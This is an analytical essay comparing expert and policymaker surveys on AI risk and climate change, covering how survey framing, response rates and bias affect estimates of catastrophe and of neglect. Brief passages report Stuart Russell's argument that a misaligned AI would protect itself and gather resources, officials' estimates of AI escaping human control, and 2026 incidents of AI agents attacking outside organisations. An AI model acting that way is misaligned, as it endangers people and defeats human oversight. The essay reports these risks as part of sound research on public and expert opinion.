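Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, describes how AI Impacts conducted the latest survey. The team emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023, and received 2,052 replies. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580. (AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.)

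The survey question measures neglect more directly than any budget can, but it has respondents compare their ideal level with the current one, which keeps changing. Funding for AI safety grew more than fiftyfold between 2017 and 2025. If respondents had a particular budget in mind, support for "more" should have fallen as funding grew, unless they also came to think the problem was bigger or more urgent.

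Respondents did come to think AI safety was more urgent. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By December 2024 that date had moved to 2042. But few respondents probably know how much is spent on AI safety, and the survey can't separate these explanations. It is good evidence that most of the researchers who replied think AI safety should have a higher priority, but not of how much higher.

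The definition of safety research is also broad. AI Impacts told respondents to include any AI research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems, beyond the reduction that comes from improving their performance. Its examples were making models easier to interpret, mathematically verifying AI software, studying long-term existential risks, and developing policies to maximise AI's public benefits. A researcher who doesn't fear catastrophe but wants more reliable medical software could therefore answer "much more".

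Support was weaker when AI Impacts asked in 2022 about one specific danger. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a highly capable AI with a slightly wrong goal would do serious damage pursuing it, and would protect itself and acquire resources to succeed. Of the respondents who read his argument, 58% thought the problem he describes was very important or among the most important in the field. But only 27% thought working on it at the time was more valuable than working on other AI problems, and 40% thought it was less valuable.

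Difficulty may be part of the reason, since 57% considered the problem harder than others in AI. In terms of the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, respondents rated importance high but may have rated tractability low. Of these questions, the one about the value of work "today" comes closest to measuring opinion on marginal return, and the result was unfavourable. Opinions may have changed since 2022, when the most capable systems were much weaker. Still, majority support for safety research in general doesn't imply majority support for more work on preventing loss of control.

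### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts also asks for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In December 2024 the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Some respondents received a version that specified a cause or a time limit. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

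The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% little more than a year later. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% in 2023 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). This is probably partly because people answer in round numbers. If 49 out of 100 respondents say 10% or more and the rest say 5% or less, the median is 5%. If two people move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%. The doubling therefore probably overstates how much opinion changed.

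In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Researchers can expect AI to go well and still want more safety research to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

The question covers only extinction or permanent disempowerment, so it leaves out some AI risks, such as a disaster that killed millions of people but from which humanity recovered. It also combines the two outcomes, and AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents assign to literal extinction. Reports that researchers see "a 10% chance of extinction" are therefore wrong.

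The answers also depend on the wording of the question. In 2022, one group of respondents gave a median probability of 5% for a catastrophe caused by AI in any way. Another group, asked only about a catastrophe caused by a failure to control AI, gave a median of 10%, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. AI Impacts randomly assigned each person to one group, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the answers clearly don't come from careful calculation.

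Framing has a larger effect on questions about timing. In the latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date was 2098 for the full automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a similar gap of more than 69 years in the 2023 data as evidence of how much a question's framing can matter.

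People may also say 5% when they mean something far smaller. In a 2023 study led by Ezra Karger, some respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one study with this result, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher probabilities than those who haven't, which would be odd if thinking about the risk usually led people to conclude it was tiny.

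That reply makes it unlikely that the percentage format explains all the concern, but it does not show that 10% is an accurate forecast. The figures are more useful as evidence that many researchers take the possibility seriously than as inputs for economic models, in which halving the probability can halve the recommended budget.

### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London surveyed AI researchers in June and July 2024 and received 4,260 responses, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote a reply. The team sorted the replies by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each reply.

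Only 3.4% of the replies mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse through error or bad judgement (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers see AI largely as a "normal technology", and want policymakers to work on problems that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

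The 3% figure for existential risk is low partly because the answers were spread across many categories. The most common worry appeared in only about one reply in nine, and the average category had less than 3%. Existential risk ranked 16th, just behind inequality and the difficulty of explaining what models do. Another 4% of replies concerned alignment and control, which the team counted separately. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn’t tell the full story" for this reason.

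Together the two categories cover at most 7.4% of replies, but some replies about malicious use could also describe AI risk. For example, a researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus would probably have been counted under malicious use. The 3.4% is therefore not the share of researchers who worry about catastrophic harm from AI, or even the share who consider it their main concern.

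A problem's low rank in such a list also isn't evidence that it is small or well funded. Environmental harm from AI was the main worry in only 1.3% of replies, and energy and water use in 1.4%. These figures don't show that AI researchers think climate change is unimportant or that governments are doing enough about it.

A researcher can sincerely give answers to the UCL and AI Impacts questions that seem to contradict each other. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually disempower humanity, and is almost certain that fake videos will spread during the next election. If asked what worries her most, she may name the videos, because she expects them soon and has already seen some. If asked for the probability of a permanent catastrophe, she would say 10%. If asked whether society should give safety research more priority, she would say yes, possibly with both problems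 in mind.

AI Impacts' data support this interpretation. In December 2024, 83% of respondents thought that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The figures were 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals and 43% for AI causing a catastrophe. Researchers in both surveys were more concerned about misinformation than about rogue AI, so the surveys disagree much less about this ranking than their headlines suggest.

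O'Donovan and colleagues reasonably object that the AI Impacts question puts extinction in respondents' minds by asking for its probability, and treats them as forecasters, which few of them are. But an open question records only the first thing that comes to mind. The UCL result is good evidence that extinction doesn't preoccupy most AI researchers, but weak evidence against the claim that AI risk is neglected, because people can want more work on a problem that isn't their biggest worry.

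### Agreement on research, disagreement on speed

Most respondents want more safety research, but they are evenly divided on whether AI should advance faster or slower. When AI Impacts asked in December 2024 what global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9% between the last two surveys.

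If 72% want more safety research and 34% want slower progress, at least 38% want more safety research but not slower progress. The 72% figure therefore shows support for more work on safety, which a government or company could do while development continued at the same speed or faster. It can't be used as support for a pause or any other rule that delays new models.

Many AI researchers see both large risks and large benefits. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, Bao, Calice and Brossard classed 41% as ambivalent in this sense, compared with 21% of the public. In UCL's own survey, 9% of respondents thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, while 87% thought that the benefits are greater or that the two are balanced.

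A smaller survey, of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, comes closer to a forced choice. 77% of respondents chose designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. But most people would find it hard to argue against an "acceptable" balance, and the choice involved no money.

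Researchers who want more safety work may still disagree about who should do it. Two-thirds of UCL's respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 international experts, who answered in rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the group's responses. This method lets experts learn from one another, but it also tends to bring their answers closer together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who answered independently.

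The MIT AI Risk Initiative's Delphi study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, divides responsibility for a risk into three parts: an obligation to lead the response, the skills and resources to respond, and a role in causing the harm. These parts can fall to different organisations. For example, a company may cause a danger and employ the engineers who could fix it, while a government has a duty to protect the public but few engineers of its own. The initiative concludes that responsibility is spread across the AI ecosystem. A problem can then stay neglected even when most experts want more done, because each organisation can leave the work to another.

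### Who answered and who did not

About 90% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not reply. If the people most worried about AI were the most likely to answer, the 72% figure for support for more safety research would be too high. Support among those who didn't reply would have to be below about 48% for overall support to fall below half. A gap that large between the two groups is possible.

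Estimates can depend heavily on who is surveyed. Two polls surveyed people who had chosen to spend time on AI risk. Before a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard University, the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts question, and their mean estimate was 50.5%. In a February 2026 poll of leading figures in AI safety, the median estimate for a similar catastrophe before 2100 was 25%.

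AI Impacts tries to avoid this problem by writing individually to every author it can find at the chosen venues. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents were paid, so people with no particular interest in AI risk had a reason to take part. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, which means few people quit in protest at the questions about extinction.

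The best evidence on whether activists skewed the result on stakes comes from researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment in 2023 was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to have answered a survey because of it, so activists probably did not produce this result. The comparison does not cover the question about priorities, and it is weaker evidence for the 2024 survey, which had a response rate of 10%, compared with 15% in 2023.

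AI Impacts criticises the UCL survey for a response rate of 4%, while the UCL team reports 7.6%. Both figures are right. The UCL team invited 99,516 AI preprint authors, without offering payment. Of these, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 responses (about 4%). UCL's larger sample doesn't make its results more accurate if the people who replied are unrepresentative. The two surveys also reached different populations, because UCL's sample included social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who use it.

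Surveys can also be biased in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may contain too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. AI Impacts found that women were about a third less likely than average to answer its 2023 survey and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to answer, but gave higher probabilities of catastrophe. These biases partly offset each other, and AI Impacts considers them small.

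In a 2025 survey of AI experts, Severin Field found that those more familiar with safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Learning the concepts may persuade people that the danger is real, or people who are already worried may read more about it. The link seems weaker in the AI Impacts data, where researchers who had thought a great deal about advanced AI gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers.

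Researchers also benefit from saying that their field needs more funding. This may explain some of their support for safety research, because the definition is wide enough to include work that many of them do or could easily start doing. But most AI researchers work on other things, and their own projects might get less if society gave safety higher priority. In 2023, only 10% of respondents reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. If the same share of the 2024 sample had that interest, and all of them wanted more safety research, excluding them would lower the 72% only to about 69%. Self-interest also does little to explain the rise since 2016, because researchers wanted funding just as much then.

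The organisations that run the surveys have their own commitments. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the 2023 survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as an existential threat. Critics quoted in the article say this focus distracts society from present harms. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please funders because funding for such surveys is easy to find, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents to reduce bias.

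That reply is only partly reassuring, since researchers can share their funders' views without any pressure. A stronger safeguard is that critics can check the analysis, because AI Impacts publishes its questions and has published the anonymised answers for 2022. The UCL team isn't neutral either. It works at a centre for responsible innovation and argues in its paper that the field of AI safety has given too much priority to speculative risks. These opinions don't invalidate either team's data, but they help explain why AI Impacts' headline is about danger and the UCL team's is about normality.

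Both surveys also provide little evidence about the views of researchers at the companies that build the most advanced models. AI Impacts believes its sample contains too few of these researchers, because their companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws names. More than three-quarters of UCL's respondents worked at universities or research organisations. In the UCL survey, about the same share of researchers in industry and in academia named existential risk, but most people in industry don't work at a leading AI company.

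The non-profit Palisade Research has published conversations with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which are summarised in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and concedes that they include too many members of safety teams to be representative. The interviews show that some well-informed insiders are very worried, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

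The age of the data is a more serious problem. The latest AI Impacts responses were more than 18 months old when they were published. They predate the far more capable models of 2026 and the incidents that summer in which AI agents attacked outside organisations. Researchers may since have become more worried because of the incidents, or less worried because of the extra money for safety.

More recent surveys provide much weaker evidence. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in the first nine days of October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Almost 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years, yet nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be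 good. With so few respondents, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points even for a random sample. The share of researchers who want a slowdown may therefore not have changed since December 2024, when 34% preferred a slower pace.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a higher figure from a new survey, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That includes those who want to stop it altogether, so it can't be compared directly with the other two figures.

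## Surveys of climate scientists and climate economists

Most climate experts who answer surveys expect governments to miss their Paris Agreement targets, which are to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Since 2021, two news organisations and a team of academics have each asked IPCC authors how much warming they expect by 2100. In all three surveys, most respondents expected more than 2°C.

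### What IPCC authors expect

Scientific American's *Top Climate Scientists Are Skeptical That Nations Will Rein in Global Warming* (2021), reprinted from *Nature*, describes that journal's poll of scientists who wrote the IPCC's latest report on the physical science of climate change. Scimex's *Nearly two-thirds of surveyed climate experts foresee at least 3°C warming* notes that the poll appeared as a news feature, not a research paper. Wynes and colleagues ran a peer-reviewed survey of a wider group of IPCC authors. The Guardian then approached senior authors of every IPCC report since 2018. The news site Common Dreams reports 383 replies, while Jaynes (2024), in *Nearly 75% of Climate Experts Blame ‘Lack of Political Will’*, reports 380.

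| Survey | When | Replies | Response rate | Warming expected by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Nature* | October 2021 | 92 of 233 | 40% | 60% expected at least 3°C |
| Wynes and colleagues | October–December 2022 | 211 of 909 | 23% | 86% expected more than 2°C; the median was 2.7°C |
| The Guardian | 2024 | About 380 of 843 | 45% | 77% expected at least 2.5°C; nearly half expected at least 3°C |

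A smaller share expected 3°C in 2024 than in 2021, but the two surveys reached different groups of authors, so the drop doesn't show that scientists became more hopeful.

The answers are also rough. In the survey by Wynes and colleagues, 58% of respondents thought there was at least an even chance of reaching 3°C of warming. The median best estimate of peak warming was 2.7°C, so some respondents must have given 3°C at least an even chance while naming a lower figure as most likely. The median respondent also expected net zero, when people remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit, in 2075. In published scenarios, a date that early usually goes with less than 2°C of warming. Respondents may believe that climate models underestimate warming, or they may have answered more hopefully when asked about something good, but Wynes and colleagues could not tell which.

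Authors who study the effects of warming gave a median chance of 60% that it would reach 3°C, compared with 40% among those who study how to cut emissions. The team had predicted this difference, reasoning that people who work on solutions find it easier to think of reasons for hope. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other three questions.

### What authors think their colleagues believe

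Wynes and colleagues also asked each author to guess the average answer of all the respondents, and offered the most accurate guesser a $100 donation to a charity of their choice. The median guess for peak warming was 2.7°C, the same as the median personal estimate.

Individual authors judged their colleagues' views less accurately than the group did, because they assumed that others thought as they did. The correlation between their own estimates of peak warming and their guesses about colleagues was 0.62, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect match in ranking. Across the four questions, the correlation ranged from 0.55 to 0.78, well above the average of 0.31 in a review of 115 earlier tests of this "false-consensus effect". Authors with unusually high or low expectations therefore tended to believe they were close to the average. A scientist who tells a reporter what "most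 of us" expect may mainly be describing their own view.

Respondents also slightly overestimated their colleagues' optimism. They guessed that others expected net zero in 2070, but the median personal answer was 2075. Wynes and colleagues suggest that this could be weak evidence that climate scientists hold back alarming predictions in public.

### From a forecast to a complaint

Most respondents expect the world to miss the Paris target, but their forecasts don't show what they think governments should give up to meet it. An IPCC author can expect 2.7°C of warming and still think that governments are doing about as much as they reasonably can.

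Most of the Guardian's respondents blamed a lack of political will, which comes closer to judging the response to climate change, but that phrase can describe very different problems. Ministers may not care about the climate, voters may reject a fuel tax, or each country may be waiting for the others to move first. Politics is also not the main expertise of most people who study the atmosphere. Damon Matthews, an IPCC author who worked on the 2022 survey, told the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability that policy and social change will determine how quickly emissions fall, and that "the full range of outcomes is still very much on the table".

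The most worried authors may also have been the most willing to reply. In the *Nature* survey, 88% of respondents called global warming a "crisis", and more than 60% had felt anxiety, grief or other distress about it. Two-thirds said they engaged in climate advocacy, although for most of them this included giving speeches or publishing. About one in six of all respondents had joined a demonstration, but nearly three-quarters thought the IPCC itself should stay out of advocacy. In another survey of scientists, reported by UC San Diego, 29% had taken part in advocacy and 10% in civil disobedience. Those respondents also chose to take part, so their answers don't show what non-respondents are like.

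Under the extreme assumption that every author who didn't respond to *Nature*'s invitation expected less than 3°C, the share expecting at least 3°C would fall from 60% to 24%. Wynes and colleagues adjusted the results of their own survey to match the gender, home continent and specialism of IPCC authors as a whole, and the averages barely changed. This makes some kinds of bias less likely, but the adjustment can't correct for differences in worry, because nobody has measured worry among those who didn't reply.

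### Economists on whether to act

Economists have answered a more direct question about the response. Howard and Sylvan (2021), in *Gauging Economic Consensus on Climate Change*, invited 2,169 economists who had published on climate change in leading journals since 1994, and 738 of them (34%) took part in February 2021. Respondents chose the statement that best described their views:

- "Immediate and drastic action is necessary": 74%
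- "Some action should be taken now": 24%
- "More research is needed before action is taken", "This is not a serious problem" or no answer: about 2% altogether

Only five respondents to the 2021 survey said that climate change was not a serious problem. When Howard and Sylvan surveyed a similar but smaller group in 2015, half said drastic action was needed. Nearly 80% of the 2021 respondents said they had become more concerned over the previous five years, and extreme weather was the most common influence on their views.

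Almost all the respondents wanted some action, so the disagreement was over how much. "Drastic" has no agreed meaning, and the statement doesn't specify a cost. In response to a more specific question about reaching net zero by 2050, 66% thought the benefits would probably outweigh the costs, and 12% disagreed.

The economists' own estimates suggest that the costs and benefits of cutting emissions are closer than the word "drastic" implies. Respondents put the cost of cutting emissions at 3–4% of GDP in some scenarios, and the damage from continued warming at about 5% of GDP a year by 2075. Cutting emissions would prevent only part of that damage, and much of the cost would come decades earlier. The argument for fast action is stronger if warming is severe, because respondents expected damage to rise from about $30 trillion a year in 2075 on the current trend to more than $140 trillion at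 5°C. But these questions were harder, and only 212 to 342 people answered them.

Worried economists may have been more likely to reply, though this probably didn't create the majority for drastic action. If 38% of those who didn't reply held the same view, it would still be the majority view among everyone invited. A bigger concern is that everyone in the sample had chosen to study climate change, and people who think a problem is minor seldom build a career on it. Axios' *Economists* (2021) also describes Howard and Sylvan's employer, the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University, as left-leaning. The institute treats the result as a reason for policymakers to act, which is more than an opinion poll can show.

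Expert surveys can also supply assumptions for economic models. Howard and Sylvan report that the social cost of carbon rose more than tenfold when they ran one model with the damages and discount rate their 2015 respondents preferred. They also note that in 2017 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended expert judgement for parts of such models but warned against using it to estimate damages.

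In February 2026 the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker published the views of 68 climate scientists, who said that economic models systematically underestimate the harm from climate change because they leave out tipping points and failures that spread from one system to another, according to Common Dreams' *Scientists Warn 'Garbage' Models Underestimate Risk of Economic Collapse From Climate Crisis* (2026). Climate scientists are well placed to say which physical dangers a model omits but have less expertise in how an economy would cope with them, so their views are better evidence that the estimates are too low than of how much too low they are. A research synthesis described in Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher* also concludes that earlier work substantially underestimated the social cost of carbon.

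### What each group says is missing

The share of climate economists who want drastic action (74%) is not directly comparable to the share of AI researchers who want AI safety research to have higher priority (72%), because the two surveys treated research in opposite ways. AI Impacts treated more research as part of the response, while Howard and Sylvan offered it as a reason to delay action, and almost nobody chose it. An economist could reject that option and still want a larger research budget.

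The samples also differ, because AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in general, few of whom specialise in AI's dangers. A fairer comparison might be with energy engineers or economists of all kinds, who could be less worried than climate specialists. On policies other than research, climate economists largely agree that governments should act soon, while AI researchers are split over whether to slow AI development.

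Most of the Guardian's respondents said political will was missing, which is also compatible with $2 trillion a year of climate finance. Climate change can receive plenty of money even if governments are unwilling to tax carbon, close coal plants or let companies build power lines through marginal constituencies.

In 2025 *New Scientist* invited nearly 800 IPCC contributors to answer questions about solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. Only 120 replied. According to the information site SRM360, 68% of them counted reduced support for cutting emissions among the most serious risks. Even if the world were certain to pass 2°C of warming, 64% opposed considering the technology's use and 21% were in favour. Shaun Fitzgerald, who directs Cambridge's Centre for Climate Repair, which works on such interventions, saw the results as a sign of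 growing awareness that "we have not done what is necessary", according to the centre's *IPCC opinions on solar geoengineering*.

### Is the science settled enough to move the money?

If the problem is a lack of political will, more climate research may seem a poor use of money. Some climate scientists have proposed a moratorium on it, according to The Conversation. A milder proposal is to move money from climate physics to ways of cutting emissions and adapting to climate change.

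The case for moving money depends on which decisions new findings could change. Suppose a government has decided to cut emissions as fast as voters will allow. Learning that a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause 3°C of warming rather than 2.5°C might not change its plans, but a cheaper heat pump could, because voters would accept a faster transition if it cost them less. Research on solutions can therefore reduce the political will that a policy needs.

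The argument is much weaker for adaptation. Better physics could keep a city from building a sea wall that is too low or needlessly expensive. The physics is also unfinished. The Earth's energy imbalance, the gap between the heat the planet absorbs and the heat it gives off, has doubled in recent decades, according to an annual study by more than 70 scientists described in The Korea Herald's *Scientists warn of record heat, threats to climate monitoring*. New findings still influence experts. About three in ten of the economists surveyed by Howard and Sylvan named new climate science among the things that had most affected their views.

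The same 70 scientists warned in 2026 that funding decisions in the United States and elsewhere threaten the satellites, buoys and weather stations behind these measurements. Peter Thorne, one of them, said that observation systems were "actively degrading or at risk" for the first time in his lifetime. The scientists use about 40 global datasets in their work, so they have a professional interest in the funding, but they are also likely to be the first to notice when the data deteriorate. They are asking only to keep existing measurements, which a government could do while spending most new research money on solutions. Neither the warning nor the proposed moratorium shows what most climate scientists want, because the scientists involved spoke only for themselves.

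## Surveys of policymakers and other leaders

Politicians, officials and executives decide how much to spend on reducing risks such as climate change and AI. Two large surveys, one by the World Economic Forum and one by the United Nations, have asked such leaders about both problems using the same scale. These surveys are the closest thing to a direct comparison of how leaders see the two.

### Climate change and AI in one ranking

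In August and September 2025, the World Economic Forum surveyed 1,302 people from business, government, universities and civil society about 33 global risks for its *Global Risks Report 2026*. They first chose the risk they thought most likely to cause a worldwide crisis in 2026. They then rated the severity of each risk over the next two years and the next ten, on a scale from 1 to 7. 1,105 people completed at least part of the severity question.

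| Risk | Likeliest crisis of 2026 | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme weather | 3rd (8% chose it) | 4th | 1st |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 13th | 24th | 3rd |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th (7%) | 2nd | 4th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8th (4%) | 30th | 5th |

Of the 33 risks, AI has the largest gap between its two severity rankings. Respondents gave both ratings in the same survey, so the jump from 30th to 5th reflects when they expect the harm, not a change of mind. AI's ten-year ranking was only one place higher than in the previous year's survey. The Forum suggests that respondents either see harm from AI as distant or count it under other headings, such as misinformation and armed conflict.

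AI ranked eighth for 2026 and 30th over two years, but the two rankings use different methods. For the first, each respondent chose a single risk, and about 50 votes put AI eighth. The second averages all respondents' ratings, so a small group of very worried people has little effect on it.

Concern about climate change fell in the short-term rankings. Extreme weather dropped from second to fourth over two years, and critical change to Earth systems dropped from 17th to 24th. Respondents also rated all the environmental risks as less severe than the previous year's respondents had, according to the World Economic Forum, so the risks did not drop only because others rose, though several economic risks did rise sharply. Some of the change could come from who answered, since the two groups were not the same people. *Global Risks Report 2025* (Elsner, Atkinson and Zahidi, 2025) drew on just over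 900 experts.

The ten-year ranking barely changed. Extreme weather stayed in first place, and about three-quarters of respondents expected a "turbulent" or "stormy" decade for the environment. Leaders seem to have become more preoccupied with trade disputes and the economy without coming to think that climate change matters less in the long run. Newspapers cut their climate coverage over the same period.

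The gap between the two horizons suggests one way both problems could be neglected. Power stations last for decades, and AI safety research may take years to produce anything useful, so much of the work has to start long before the worst harm. A minister who planned only for the next two years would rank AI and changes to Earth systems near the bottom, even if she expected both to be among the gravest dangers of the following decade. The Forum did not ask respondents what they would spend on each risk, so its data can't show whether leaders plan this way.

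A high rank also doesn't show that a risk is neglected. In the invented town with three hazards, most residents would probably rank the river first, although it already gets about 95% of the safety budget. To find neglect, we also need to measure how much people are already doing about each risk.

### Importance set against preparedness

The United Nations (2024) measured both the importance of global risks and preparedness for them. Between February and May 2024, 1,111 people from 136 countries rated the likelihood and severity of 28 risks, and the UN combined the two ratings into an importance score. Respondents also rated how well multilateral institutions (bodies through which many governments act together) could identify a risk early, reduce its likelihood and limit the damage. The preparedness score is the average of these three ratings.

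This comes closer to measuring neglect relative to stakes, with importance as a proxy for the stakes and preparedness as a proxy for existing effort. The table shows the results, with average importance calculated from the UN's published scores.

| Measure | Climate change inaction | AI and frontier technologies | Average of 28 risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Importance | 37.2 (1st) | 31.0 (17th) | 31.5 |
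| Ability to identify the risk (1–7) | 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Ability to reduce its likelihood (1–7) | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Ability to limit the damage (1–7) | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Overall preparedness (1–7) | 4.8 (highest) | 4.1 (eighth from bottom) | 4.3 |

Respondents considered climate change the most important risk and the one institutions are best prepared for. The UN then identified 11 "Global Vulnerabilities", risks that combine high importance with low preparedness, including AI but not climate inaction.

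This is only weak evidence that AI is the more neglected problem. AI's importance score is slightly below average, so it is on the list because preparedness for it is weak. If the UN had instead divided importance by preparedness, climate inaction would have scored 7.8 and AI 7.6, making climate change marginally more neglected. Neither method is clearly right, because a rating of 4 doesn't mean twice as much preparedness as a rating of 2.

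Climate change's lead over AI in preparedness also comes mostly from identifying the problem. Respondents thought international institutions were good at identifying climate change, and scored them 1.3 points higher on this than for AI. The score for limiting damage was only 0.3 points higher. This fits the complaint of many climate scientists that governments have the evidence but lack the will to act on it.

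Low preparedness can have causes other than neglect, since institutions might spend heavily on a problem and still be badly prepared because it is hard to solve. In the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, the preparedness score mixes the last two factors, so it can't replace data on spending and staffing.

The wording of the two risks also makes the comparison harder. The UN defined the climate risk as the failure or reluctance of people, companies and governments to take substantial measures. Respondents who rated it as likely were thus predicting an inadequate response, and it is unclear what being "prepared" for inaction would mean. The definition of the AI risk covers any adverse effect of progress in AI and related technology, including inequality, bias and misinformation, so it is much broader than AI risk alone.

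Respondents also named the obstacles to managing each risk. Across all 28 risks, they chose weak governance or coordination 1,568 times and a lack of political consensus 1,388 times, but inadequate funding only 640 times. "Incorrect prioritisation of risks" came fourth, chosen 871 times, and was a particular concern for environmental risks. The UN interprets this as a perceived mismatch between what governments have agreed to do and the size of the problem, which is close to saying that the risks are neglected relative to their stakes. The responses suggest that a bigger budget alone would not satisfy these respondents.

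Only 83 of the 1,111 respondents to the UN survey answered for a member state. The rest were mostly risk experts, academics and members of campaigning or charitable organisations. The UN accepted one response from each country, so fewer than half of its 193 members took part. Each respondent rated preparedness for five randomly chosen risks, so each risk received about 200 ratings, perhaps 15 of them from governments. The survey is therefore better evidence of the views of people around international institutions than of the views of governments.

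The survey results are also old. The UN released them in July 2025, according to The Independent Panel's *UN Global Risk Report Highlights Pandemic and Biorisk Vulnerabilities*, more than a year after collecting them. When surveyed, 42% of respondents expected AI and other frontier technologies to do serious harm within one to seven years, while 70% said that climate inaction was already doing so. The UN has promised a second edition by December 2026, which should show whether opinions about AI have shifted.

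### What national security officials think of AI

A survey from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reached more people with government experience. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 national security practitioners and experts, 87% of whom work or have worked for the US government. Respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and former White House staff. The median official had ten years of government service.

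The survey asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. It also asked how high a risk of catastrophe would be tolerable for the economic and strategic gains a country gets from leading in AI. The institute announced the headline result that 61% of respondents put the risk at or above the level they would accept.

Asking about an acceptable level of risk is better than asking whether governments should do "more", because respondents had to weigh the danger against something they value, and many national security officials care a great deal about American leadership in AI. A respondent who thinks the risk is 10% but would accept 2% believes there is a shortfall in safety, although we can't tell from her answer how much money would close it.

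The 61% is less impressive than it sounds, because it describes only the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions. Their answers were ranges, not exact figures:

- 25 people (45%) chose a higher range for the risk than for what they would accept.
- 9 people (16%) chose the same range for both.
- 22 people (39%) chose a lower range for the risk.

The nine who put both answers in the same range may not think the risk is too high, since someone who estimates it at 2% and would accept 4% could be among them. That leaves 25 who clearly thought the risk exceeded their limit, which is less than half of the 56 and under a quarter of the full sample. Even if the 56 were a random sample, the margin of error on the 61% would be about 13 percentage points.

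Tkeshelashvili and colleagues overstate this result in places. For example, they write that most respondents believe the risk already exceeds their personal threshold, which their figures don't support. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release from the Institute for Security and Technology, similarly misstates a finding when it says that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. The median probability respondents gave was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%.

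Most respondents apparently think people could lose control of AI without mass death. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control was 33%, but only 26% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. They may expect people to regain control, or expect most uncontrolled systems to do limited damage. Asked to rank the top threats to national security, 72% put deliberate misuse of AI by adversaries in their top three, compared with 39% for humans gradually giving up decisions to AI.

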